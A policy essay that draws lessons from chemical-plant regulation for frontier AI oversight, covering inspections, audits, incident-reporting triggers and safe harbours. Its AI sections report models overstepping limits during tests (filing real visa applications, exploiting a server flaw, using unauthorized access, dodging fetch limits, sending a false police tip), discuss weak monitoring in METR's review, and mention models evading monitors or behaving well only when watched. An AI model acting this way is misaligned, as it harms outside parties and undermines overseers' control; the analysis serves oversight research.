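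OSHA has no fixed inspection schedule for these plants either, and often inspects them after an accident or a complaint. When the CSB investigated the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, it found that OSHA had done only nine planned PSM inspections of its most thorough kind nationwide in the previous ten years, none at a refinery. OSHA then started a national programme of refinery inspections.

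In 2025, OSHA could fine a company up to $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. The EPA could seek up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Anyone who knowingly puts a false statement in a risk management plan can go to prison for up to two years. Fines can be small compared with the damage. After the West explosion, OSHA proposed a fine of $118,300, about 0.05% of the insurance-related losses.

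SB 53 allows California's attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Since a large developer has revenue above $500 million, each penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But fines deter only if someone is likely to discover the violation, and SB 53 gives no state agency a routine power to inspect a developer. An AI regulator with that power would have a big advantage over the EPA, because there are so few frontier developers that it could visit every one in its territory each year.

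### Safety reports that a regulator assesses

The EU's main chemical accident law is the Seveso directive, named after an Italian town where a plant released dioxin in 1976. It sorts sites into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Operators of upper-tier sites must send the regulator a safety report showing that they have identified their major accident hazards and taken the necessary measures to prevent them. These operators must review the report at least every five years. The regulator examines the report, tells the operator its conclusions, and must prohibit the operation if the measures are seriously deficient. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless the regulator has set other intervals based on each site's hazards.

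Britain kept this system after leaving the EU. Its Health and Safety Executive assesses the reports together with an environmental regulator, and charges the operator for the time this takes. The rules are stricter for offshore oil and gas. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain barred operators from running an installation until the regulator had accepted the installation's safety case.

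An American inspector generally has to find a breach of a rule, whereas a British operator has to persuade the regulator that its measures are adequate. The British approach makes it harder for an operator to satisfy the law with a weak analysis. But an assessor can approve a good report about a badly maintained site, and the Buncefield depot, where the padlock was missing from the level switch, was an upper-tier site. The regulator therefore has to inspect sites as well as read reports, and has to understand the plant nearly as well as its operator does.

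### The proposal for California's refineries

On 6 August 2012, a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, near San Francisco. A cloud of hot vapour engulfed nineteen workers. Eighteen got out before it ignited, and the nineteenth, a firefighter inside a fire engine, escaped through the flames. About 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment. The CSB found that Chevron's own specialists had warned about this type of corrosion for years. State inspectors had made three planned visits to the refinery since 2006, spending about 150 hours in total, and had issued no citations or fines.

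In December 2013 the CSB published a draft report proposing that California adopt the safety case model, under which a refinery would have to show a well-staffed regulator that it had reduced its risks as far as reasonably practicable. The board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, cited insurance figures suggesting that American refineries lost about three times as much to accidents as European ones.

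In January 2014, two of the three board members voted against adopting the draft and asked for more work. They were not convinced that the model would reduce accidents, or that California could run it. The refining industry made similar objections. California had seven specialist inspectors for more than 1,600 plants at the time. A regulator that cannot hire enough engineers may approve whatever the company sends. The insurance comparison was weak evidence, because refineries on the two continents differ in age, size and equipment as well as regulation. The board approved a final report on the subject later in 2014.

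California strengthened its existing system instead. Since October 2017, refineries have had to study how corrosion and wear could damage their equipment, consider inherently safer measures first, assess their safety culture, and review the effects of staff cuts. Workers gained a larger role, including the authority to stop unsafe work. The state also hired more inspectors, paid for by fees on refineries. These changes cover much of what a good safety case would contain, but no regulator has to accept a refinery's analysis before the refinery operates.

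The EU has already chosen something close to the Seveso approach for AI. The Commission receives developers' model reports and can demand more information, test the model itself, and in serious cases restrict it or remove it from the market. The Commission does not have to approve the report first. As in California, whether this works will depend on how many AI Office staff can tell a good report from a bad one.

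### Three rules and a proposal

The EPA has changed its mind about outside audits three times since 2017 and may be about to do so again:

| Version | Main changes | When an outside audit is due |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 rule | Added outside audits, root cause investigations, and a safer technology analysis for some plants | After one reportable accident |
| 2019 rule | Withdrew all of these | Never |
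| 2024 rule | Restored them and added new duties, including backup power for leak monitors and a right for workers to stop dangerous work | After one reportable accident |
| 2026 proposal | Would withdraw most of the 2024 additions but keep root cause investigations | Never, or after two reportable accidents in five years |

Owners had until 2021 or later to comply with the main prevention duties in the 2017 rule. The EPA first tried to postpone the whole rule, but an appeals court struck down the delay in 2018, calling it a "mockery of the statute", as Earthjustice notes. The ruling had little practical effect because the EPA rescinded duties, including the outside audits, in December 2019, before they applied to anyone, according to its *Final Risk Management Program (RMP) Reconsideration Rule*.

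The 2024 rule may go the same way. Owners must comply with most of it, including the outside audits, by 10 May 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). Industry groups asked the EPA to reconsider the rule, and the agency refused in December 2024. Under a new administration, it announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider, and it published its proposal in February 2026. In August, Spencer Fane reported that a final rule was expected later in the year, but the EPA had not issued one by early December. Until it does, the 2024 rule and its deadlines remain the law.

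The EPA now puts the cost of the 2024 rule at about $257 million a year, after correcting a calculation error that had inflated the figure. The proposal would save between $235 million and $240 million of this, or more than nine-tenths. It would withdraw the requirements for the audits and for backup power for monitors, most of the safer technology duties, workers' new rights to stop work and report problems anonymously, and owners' duty to explain why they rejected certain safety recommendations.

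Outside audits account for only about $7.5 million a year, or 3% of the total, so cost is a minor part of the case against them. The EPA's main argument is that it lacks data. It says audits brought clear benefits when it required them in settlements with individual companies, but it can't tell which other plants would benefit or whether there are enough qualified auditors. This is a fair description of the evidence, but the agency is partly responsible for the lack of data. It has required outside audits twice, and it withdrew the first requirement before it could collect any results.

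The agency also says that it can't predict which plants will have a second accident, and that 65% of the 801 plants that had one between 2004 and 2013 did not have another within ten years. The other 35% did. By the EPA's count, 757 plants, about 6% of all those covered, had at least one accident between 2014 and 2023. A plant that has had one accident therefore seems five or six times as likely to have another in the next decade as an ordinary plant is to have any. The agency itself calls a past accident one of the best predictors of another.

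The second option in the proposal is meant to produce the missing data. Plants with two accidents in five years would need an outside audit and would have to send data on it to the EPA. The requirement would expire after ten years unless the agency renewed it. Only 57 plants had more than one accident between 2019 and 2023, so ten years might produce a little over a hundred cases. The results would also probably make the audits look more effective than they are, because a plant that has just had two accidents has often been unlucky as well as careless, and would tend to have fewer in the next five years even without an audit. The EPA could avoid this problem by choosing at random which eligible plants to audit first.

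### Whether accidents fell

In 2024 the EPA justified its new rule partly by the accidents that were still happening under the old one. EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule* (2024) predicted that the changes would reduce how often chemicals escaped and the harm they did. Two years later the agency emphasised how much the number of accidents had already fallen. Its proposal counts 147 in 2014, at 12,396 plants, and 81 in 2023, at 11,510 plants. The rate fell from 1.19 to 0.70 accidents per 100 plants, or by about 41%. (Elsewhere the same document gives 147 and 81 as the totals for Program 3 plants alone, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong.)

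Earthjustice, commenting for a group of environmental and health organisations, argued that the fall was largely an illusion. The EPA had used copies of its database from 2020 and 2023. By April 2026, owners had added hundreds of older incidents:

| Year | EPA's count | April 2026 database |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 147 | 204 |
| 2016 | 129 | 158 |
| 2018 | 105 | 152 |
| 2019 | 119 | 160 |
| 2020 | 85 | 110 |
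| 2023 | 81 | 123 |

The newer database lists 1,503 incidents from 2014 to 2023, while the EPA's analysis includes 1,095, or 27% fewer. Earthjustice thinks even the newer figures for recent years are too low, because many owners report an accident only when they next update their plan, which can be five years later. Its allies had also found news reports of at least 296 incidents since 2021 that were missing from the database in January 2026.

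Some of the gap may come from different definitions. Earthjustice's count includes incidents for which the owner reported no harm, which often don't have to go into a plan's accident history. Of the 1,829 incidents between 2011 and 2020, 1,265 had reported harm. Owners must add a reportable accident within six months, so if most of the late additions were reportable, many owners have been breaking the rule without consequences.

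Earthjustice is right that the EPA's figure for 2023 is too low to rely on, but its own data don't support its claim that the number of incidents has been roughly constant. It reports an average of 182 a year for both 2011 to 2020 and 2004 to 2025, but averages over such long periods can hide a trend. Its figures imply about 230 incidents a year from 2011 to 2013 and about 140 a year from 2018 to 2020. The pandemic cut production in 2020, but the number in 2019 was already about 30% below the average for 2011 to 2013. Reporting for all of these years should now be complete. So accidents probably fell during the 2010s, though it is hard to say how much they have fallen since then.

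It is much harder to say why accidents fell. Hardly any of the duties added in 2017 or 2024 had taken effect, so they can't explain much of the fall. The 1996 rule might explain it, but so might better instruments, pressure from insurers, the closure of old plants or lower production. The EPA takes the fall as evidence that most plants already have good prevention programmes. This may be true, but it doesn't show that further measures would fail, and a fall under the basic rules could equally be a reason to build on them.

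Researchers would ideally compare similar plants with and without the rule, but it has applied nationwide since 1999. New Jersey offers a partial comparison, because it has long had stricter requirements than other states, including one to consider safer technology. In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates in places with such programmes were no lower than the national average, and cited this as a reason to withdraw its own requirement. By 2022 it had decided, more convincingly, that New Jersey had too few accidents to draw a conclusion, since the industries in question had between zero and two a year there.

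The academic literature doesn't settle whether filing a plan made a plant safer. Kleindorfer, Belke and colleagues analysed the accident histories in the first plans that owners filed (*Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry*, 2003). Larger plants and those with more hazardous chemicals tended to have more accidents. But those accidents mostly happened before the first plans were due, so the study couldn't test the effect of filing.

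There is stronger evidence that inspections reduce ordinary workplace injuries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared California workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with similar ones it had not. The workplaces picked for inspection had 9.4% fewer injury claims, and their claims cost 26% less. Falls and cuts are common enough to count in this way, but explosions are not. A company can also have a good record on falls and cuts while neglecting the risk of explosions, and BP's Texas City refinery had a low injury rate before it exploded.

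Rare disasters also make cost estimates unreliable. The EPA calculates that the duty to adopt safer technology would have to cut accident losses at the affected plants by at least 60% to pay for itself, and knows of no evidence that it would. But a few accidents cause most of those losses. Six of the 43 refineries that use hydrofluoric acid accounted for 89% of the group's losses over ten years. The duty might therefore have seemed well worth its cost if it had prevented the worst one or two accidents, but not if it had prevented only small ones.

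The same is true of deaths. Owners reported 113 deaths between 2004 and 2025, according to Earthjustice, while Bhopal killed at least fifteen times as many people in one accident. A rule that halved the chance of a similar accident in the United States could be well worth having, but twenty years of accident counts would not show its effect. The counts would also leave out the 15 deaths at West, because ammonium nitrate isn't on the EPA's list.

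An AI regulator will have even less to count, since there are few developers and, so far, no catastrophe. Incident reports will probably also increase at first as companies get better at noticing problems, and critics could easily mistake that increase for failure. Measuring things that happen often would be better. For example, a regulator could have testers imitate a misbehaving model on agreed dates that the monitoring staff don't know, and record how often the staff notice and how long they take to respond. These tests would need to start before the new duties take effect, to provide a baseline.

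### Who audits AI developers

SB 53 does not require audits. An earlier version of the bill would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of large developers. This suits AI better than the EPA's approach of waiting for an accident, because the first serious accident might be the one the law is meant to prevent.

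The White House accord will probably produce audits sooner, since the six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. But the minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before they have agreed standards to audit against. Without them, an auditor can still do useful work, such as checking whether a company follows its own safety framework, but can't easily judge whether the framework is good enough.

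The companies will also choose and pay their auditors, which is known to make audits less reliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, in which each plant hired its own auditor, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

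The risk from an AI model is harder to measure than pollution, so repeating the measurements would be harder for AI. But the other two changes would transfer easily. Developers could pay a fee to the regulator, which would assign the auditors. The FRONTIER Act would require outside verifiers to hold a federal licence, which would help to exclude incompetent ones, but a competent verifier might still be reluctant to upset a client that can replace it.

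The EPA's 2024 rule addresses a related conflict by barring members of an outside audit team from taking a job with the owner for two years after the report. The agency now proposes to drop the ban, partly because it could discourage some of the few qualified experts from doing audits. The shortage is likely to be worse in AI, where the people best able to audit a developer often have friends there or would like to work there. A shorter ban, along with publishing the auditors' previous employers, might be a reasonable compromise.

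### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, an outside organisation that tests and evaluates AI models, has already reviewed one developer's account of its own risks. Anthropic had stated that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (their pursuing aims it didn't intend) was low. METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026.

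METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This is like a chemical plant inspector concluding that the neighbours are safe because the tank is small, without having much confidence in the valves. That conclusion stops being reassuring once the company gets a bigger tank, and AI developers release more capable models every few months. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

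METR saw some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful person who read everything public would therefore probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. Anthropic also deserves some credit for showing them to a critic, which no American law required. But another developer could refuse to show its withheld material to anyone, or choose a friendlier reviewer.

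An audit law could deal with this by giving the auditor a right to see whatever the developer removed from its published documents, and requiring the auditor to state publicly whether the missing material makes the risk look higher or lower. The auditor could do this in a sentence or two without revealing the details. The auditor should also have to say why it thinks the risk is acceptable. If the reason is that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm, the developer should need a new audit before it uses a more capable model.

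## Reporting accidents and near misses

Inspectors seldom visit chemical plants, so the government depends on owners to tell it when something goes wrong. After a serious release, an owner may have to make several reports, the first within minutes. The owner must also investigate near misses, but doesn't have to report them to any agency. The AI laws now in force require reports mainly after somebody has been hurt, and none of them requires an investigation of near misses.

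### The deadlines after a chlorine leak

Suppose a plant has two connected one-ton containers of chlorine, enough for both OSHA's and the EPA's rules to apply. At 2 a.m. a valve fails. About 200 pounds of gas escape and drift over the fence, and a worker who breathes some of it spends two nights in hospital. The company has four deadlines to meet:

- Immediately, it must call the National Response Center, a federal hotline that the Coast Guard runs, and the state and local emergency authorities. This applies to any release of 10 pounds of chlorine or more within a day, and the EPA generally regards a call as late if it comes more than 15 minutes after the discovery.
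- By 10 a.m., eight hours after the release, it must report to the CSB. If it has already called the hotline, it can simply pass on the hotline's reference number within 30 minutes of that call.
- Within 24 hours, it must tell OSHA that a worker is in hospital. For a death the limit is eight hours.
- Within 48 hours, it must begin its own investigation.

The CSB's rule (40 CFR part 1604) applies when a release causes a death, a serious injury (one that leads to hospital admission) or substantial property damage (an estimated $1 million or more, on or off the site). These tests depend on actual harm, so they leave little room for argument about what might have happened. The rule has no minimum quantity and isn't limited to listed chemicals, so it would have covered the ammonium nitrate explosion at West.

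If the same gas had escaped without hurting anyone or doing costly damage, the company would still have had to call the hotline and investigate, but it would not have had to report to the CSB or OSHA. If the valve had failed but a second valve had held the gas back, the company would not have had to tell anyone outside the plant.

The company might still have had to investigate. OSHA's standard requires an investigation of any incident that caused a catastrophic release or "could reasonably have resulted in" one. The investigation team must include someone who knows the process, and a contractor's employee if the contractor's work was involved. Its report must give the contributing factors and recommendations. The company must then resolve each recommendation, review the report with the workers whose jobs it affects, and keep the report for five years.

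Near-miss reports stay with the company unless an inspector asks for them, and the risk management plan gives only the date of the latest investigation. If the same model of valve nearly failed at twenty plants, no official would be able to notice the pattern. The company also decides whether an event could reasonably have been catastrophic and so must be investigated, and a manager who doesn't want to pay for an investigation can usually find a reason to decide that it couldn't have been.

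Britain makes companies report some near misses to the government. Its regulations list "dangerous occurrences" that companies must report even if nobody is hurt, such as the sudden escape of 500 kilograms or more of a flammable gas in the open air. A fixed quantity makes a near miss nearly as easy to identify as an injury.

### Twenty-nine years without a reporting rule

When Congress created the CSB in 1990, it told the board to write a regulation requiring companies to report accidental releases. The board opened in 1998 and didn't write one. It relied on news reports and alerts from the National Response Center, which were often incomplete. In 2009 it asked the public for ideas about a rule, then dropped the matter.

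Environmental groups sued the board in 2017. In *Air Alliance Houston v. CSB* (2019), a federal judge found that the board's limited staff and other priorities did not excuse the delay, and gave it twelve months to issue a rule. The board published the rule in February 2020, more than 29 years after Congress had asked for it.

Companies have since sent the board roughly a hundred reports a year. The board lists the accidents on its website, and in January 2025 it began publishing volumes of short accounts that describe what happened and give a probable cause. The first volume covered 26 accidents. Most of the accounts are of accidents that the board did not investigate in full. Outsiders can also use the list to check other records. The EPA's accident counts for recent years are too low, partly because owners update their plans late, so an accident that is on the board's list but missing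 from the owner's plan is worth asking about.

The delay is a reason to put the essential parts of a reporting duty in the law itself. SB 53 puts its triggers and deadlines in the statute. The FRONTIER Act also sets the triggers and the deadline, but leaves most of what a report must contain to later regulations. If Congress wants those regulations, it should set a date for issuing them and say what applies if they are late.

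### What AI developers must report

A short list of events triggers most of the AI reporting duties. Several of these events involve a model's weights, which are the numbers a developer sets during training. The weights make up the finished model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Theft of or tampering with weights, or loss of control, if it kills or injures someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Largely the same as SB 53 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; under the code, also a serious cybersecurity breach | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; a model deceiving its developer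 to get around controls; harm from a catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, whichever authority is appropriate | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post |
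| Required contents | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Largely the same as SB 53 | Under the code: dates, harm, chain of events, model, response, root cause | Date, why the event qualifies, whether internal use was involved; the rest left to regulation |
| Near misses | Only through the deception trigger | Only through the deception trigger | No separate report, but the code asks for near-miss data connected with a serious incident | Some, because three of the four triggers require no harm |
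| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Mostly not covered before the model is on the market | Covered |

SB 53 covers stolen or altered weights only when the theft or tampering "results in death or bodily injury", and loss of control only when it is "causing death or bodily injury". A foreign government could steal the most capable model in California without hurting anyone, and the developer would not have to report it under this law. If the thieves later used the model in an attack, the developer might still not have to report the theft, because it might never learn that its model was involved. A model that breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI models did at Hugging Face in July 2026, does not count as a reportable loss of control unless someone is hurt.

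The federal bill drops the injury requirement for both triggers, which matters more than its shorter deadline. But it doesn't clearly define "loss of control." The term could cover any model that leaves its test environment, even for a minute, or only a model that the developer was unable to stop. Companies with legal advice will prefer the narrower reading because it would require them to report fewer incidents.

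The EU code has the most detailed timetable. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other harm. The deadline for breaches is reasonably shorter than the one for deaths because a breach may still be spreading when the report arrives. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The chemical rules likewise require a quick call first and an explanation later. Separate deadlines are useful because a warning is usually needed before investigators can explain the causes.

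### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed visa applications with the US government during a test. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) counts one application in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete. A State Department official said that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems.

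The applications were one of several episodes in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

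SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report the visa applications, because nobody was hurt, nobody took the weights, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model deceived Anthropic. The RAISE Act would not have required a report either, had it been in force. The EU's rules would not have applied, because nobody suffered serious harm, and a model still under test may not be on the European market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the applications would be reportable if "loss of control" includes a model leaving its assigned task. In that case Anthropic would have been late, because it found the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, at least eight days later.

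Whether this was a near miss in the chemical sense depends on whether one considers the visa forms or the safeguard that failed. Twenty unfinished forms could hardly have caused a disaster, so a company applying OSHA's test to them alone could reasonably decide not to investigate. The failed safeguard was the separation between a practice system and a real one, and the same failure could be dangerous if the practice system were a copy of a bank's payment software or a power company's controls. Similarly, a chemical engineer who finds that a valve has leaked water wants to know whether valves of the same type are used to contain chlorine elsewhere.

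The dates also show why near misses are worth investigating. The first application went in three months before the other 19. If Anthropic had noticed it in May, found the cause and fixed it, the August applications would probably not have happened. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for internal evaluations. This is a stronger measure, and it belongs near the top of the EPA's order of preference.

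None of the AI deadlines would have helped between May and September, since they start when the developer discovers or identifies an incident. The CSB's eight-hour deadline runs from the release itself, which is reasonable for chlorine because people notice it. A model's actions may sit unread in a log for months. In another of Anthropic's cases, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay. A law can require developers to check their logs at set intervals, though it can't set a deadline for discovering something nobody knows about. It can also require reports to give the dates of the event, the discovery and the notification, so that the regulator can see which companies are slow to notice incidents.

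### The White House demand and the agencies' guidance

On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, responded to Anthropic's disclosure by saying that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and put right any harm. They said the process was "not optional" and told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the organisations affected. Curi and colleagues published their statement in full.

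The statement did not define an incident or name any penalty for failing to report one. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the companies, but not to any law that required disclosure. A company that wanted to comply would have had to guess whether to report a model's attempt to open a blocked website. Still, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission co-chairs the task force, and the commission can take companies to court for deceptive practices, so developers had reasons to take the demand seriously.

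The following week, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer. A day later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing.

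NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Developers should limit an agent's access to what its task needs and assume that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. They should hold drills and give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. Before restarting an agent after an incident, they should check that it is properly contained. The three reporting practices cover coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and informing the public.

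The visa applications fit the guidance's definition of a control incident fairly well, because the model went beyond its task and did something nobody had told it to do. But the definition requires the action to be "significant", and the agencies left a common way of scoring severity for future work, so each company sets its own criteria for now. Anthropic could have argued that a handful of incomplete forms was not significant, and another company might have done so.

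The guidance also excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The agencies wanted to separate AI systems that are the source of a problem from those that are the target of an attack. That distinction makes sense for research but works less well as a reporting trigger, because on the first day a company may know that its agent entered another firm's server but not whether someone tricked it into doing so. Chemical companies report a release based on its size or effects and explain the cause afterwards, and an AI reporting rule could do the same.

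Experts on AI incidents haven't settled who should report what. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information among the remaining work, along with clearer responsibilities for developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users.

### How broad a trigger should be

A reporting rule that requires an injury is easy to apply but misses most of what could be learned. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare, but not chemical plants. They cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times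 the number of harmful events. If that ratio held for the accidents companies report to the CSB, American plants would have about 30,000 near misses a year. The true number could easily be very different because the estimate comes from medicine, but near misses certainly far outnumber accidents.

A well-run system can cope with a large volume of reports, despite the usual objection that officials would be overwhelmed. Wei and Heim point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and others report safety problems in confidence. It has received more than two million reports since 1975, or about 40,000 a year, and regularly issues warnings based on them. They agree, however, that a threshold can be so low that a system fills up with material of little use. Frontier AI has far fewer companies, though each may run an enormous number of tests. A company could report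 minor events as monthly totals, sorted by type, and send full accounts only of the more serious ones.

Vague reporting triggers are a bigger danger than broad ones. When American car makers had to give regulators documents about safety defects, the rules did not make clear which documents counted. Some manufacturers denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers, and one later recalled its cars for a problem it had said was unrelated to safety. Precise triggers can also help companies avoid reporting if they exempt the wrong cases. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

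*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes what may be the broadest reporting trigger yet for AI. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a safety case arguing that the model doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the safety case would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. For example, if the developer had claimed that the model couldn't help an amateur find software flaws, and an amateur then used it to find some, the developer would have to report this even if no attack followed.

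This idea is attractive because the developer has to commit itself beforehand and near misses count automatically. But the more precise the claims in a safety case, the more events could weaken them, so a careful developer would report often and a vague one hardly ever. A regulator should take this weakness seriously, since somebody would have to reject vague safety cases. Ortega's proposal also covers only models the public can use, so it would have missed the visa applications, though Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too.

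A list on the British pattern would be easier to apply. For example, a developer might have to report whenever a model

- connects to a system outside its written test plan;
- uses a password or access token that nobody gave it for the task;
- switches off or evades software that monitors it; or
- copies its own weights, or those of another model, to an unapproved place.

The company can check each of these in its logs, whatever the model's motive and whether or not anyone was hurt. The first would have covered the visa forms, assuming the live website wasn't in the plan. A developer could try to escape the duty by writing a very loose plan, so the regulator would need access to the plan. The list would also go out of date as models cause new kinds of trouble, so the regulator would need the power to add to it without waiting for the legislature. It would probably still leave out some important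 near misses, which is a good reason to have a voluntary channel as well.

A reporting duty, like a published incident history, gives developers a reason to look less hard for incidents. A developer could also train a model to stop trying to leave its test environment and accidentally teach it to try only when it seems unlikely to be caught. Either would look to outsiders like a fall in incidents, so regulators should not judge a developer by the number of its reports alone.

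### Safe harbours

Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about near misses. A candid report may say what failed, when engineers first knew about it and which safeguard the company had decided not to buy. Another developer needs these details to avoid the same mistake, but a plaintiff or prosecutor would like to have them too, as Hoefer points out. Fear of liability is among the most common reasons people give for not reporting, according to Wei and Heim, and some firms even keep fewer records in case a court asks for them.

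A safe harbour is a legal promise that reduces this fear. It may stop the government from using a report as evidence against the person who made it, or waive a penalty for someone who reports promptly. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. People don't always do what they say they would in surveys, but there is better evidence from aviation.

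The Aviation Safety Reporting System has succeeded partly because it is separate from the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA, which can't punish pilots, receives the reports and removes the names. The FAA generally can't use a report for enforcement. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns about the violation some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

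The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also with NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it wasn't working. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join a voluntary system. Developers compete fiercely and are often reluctant to share technical details. They also have almost no unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

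Chemical law has safe harbours too. If a company makes the required call to the National Response Center, prosecutors can't use that notification against it in a criminal case, except one about false statements. The EPA also has a policy of waiving or reducing fines for companies that find their own violations, disclose them within 21 days and fix them, normally within 60 days. The policy doesn't apply if the violation caused serious actual harm. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but gives companies no similar protection from the state.

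Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both to teach lessons and to hold companies responsible, because each aim calls for a different design. It is hard to get frank accounts of mistakes from people who can be fined for what they say. An AI law could therefore set up two channels. Companies would have to report actual harm and the listed events to a regulator that can impose penalties. Reports of other near misses would go to a body without that power. NIST would be a reasonable choice, since it writes standards and doesn't enforce them, much as NASA doesn't discipline pilots.

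The second channel should be open to employees as well as companies, because the person who notices a muted alarm may not be the one who decides what the company reports. The FRONTIER Act would accept incident reports from members of the public, but as introduced it would not protect an employee who loses their job after sending one.

A safe harbour also has to be narrow enough that companies can't use it to avoid responsibility. It should protect the report but not the conduct it describes, so that a regulator who finds the same facts in the company's logs can still act on them. It should also have a time limit, so that a company gets some protection if it reports a near miss within a few days of finding it, but none if it waits until a journalist asks about it.

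## Investigating a major accident independently

The company that reports an accident usually also writes the first account of why it happened. For the worst chemical accidents, Congress added an outside investigator, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which has strong investigative powers but almost no power to act on its findings. Its best-known case is probably the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City. BP and a separate expert panel also published reports, so readers can see what the CSB's two-year investigation added.

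### What the board may and may not do

The CSB's powers come from one paragraph of the Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. 7412(r)(6), which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Legislative Authority* reproduces. The president appoints five members, with the Senate's consent, for their knowledge of fields such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering and toxicology. The board must determine the cause or probable cause of any accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial damage, and must report it to the public in writing. Its staff may

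- enter the site after showing their credentials and a written notice, inspect records and equipment, and take samples;
- make witnesses testify under oath and make companies hand over evidence;
- order a company that handles extremely hazardous substances to answer written questions by a set date; and
- study a hazard before it has caused any accident.

A company that ignores the board's request for information can face the same penalties as if it had ignored one from the EPA. Workers and their representatives have the same right to take part in the board's site inspections as in OSHA's.

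The board cannot fine companies, regulate them, order a plant to close or decide who is legally liable. Nobody may use its conclusions, findings or recommendations as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Without this bar, a sentence in a report could be worth millions of dollars to one side. Companies would send lawyers to contest the findings, investigators would spend much of their time in court, and the board might hesitate to name a probable cause that it could not prove to a jury.

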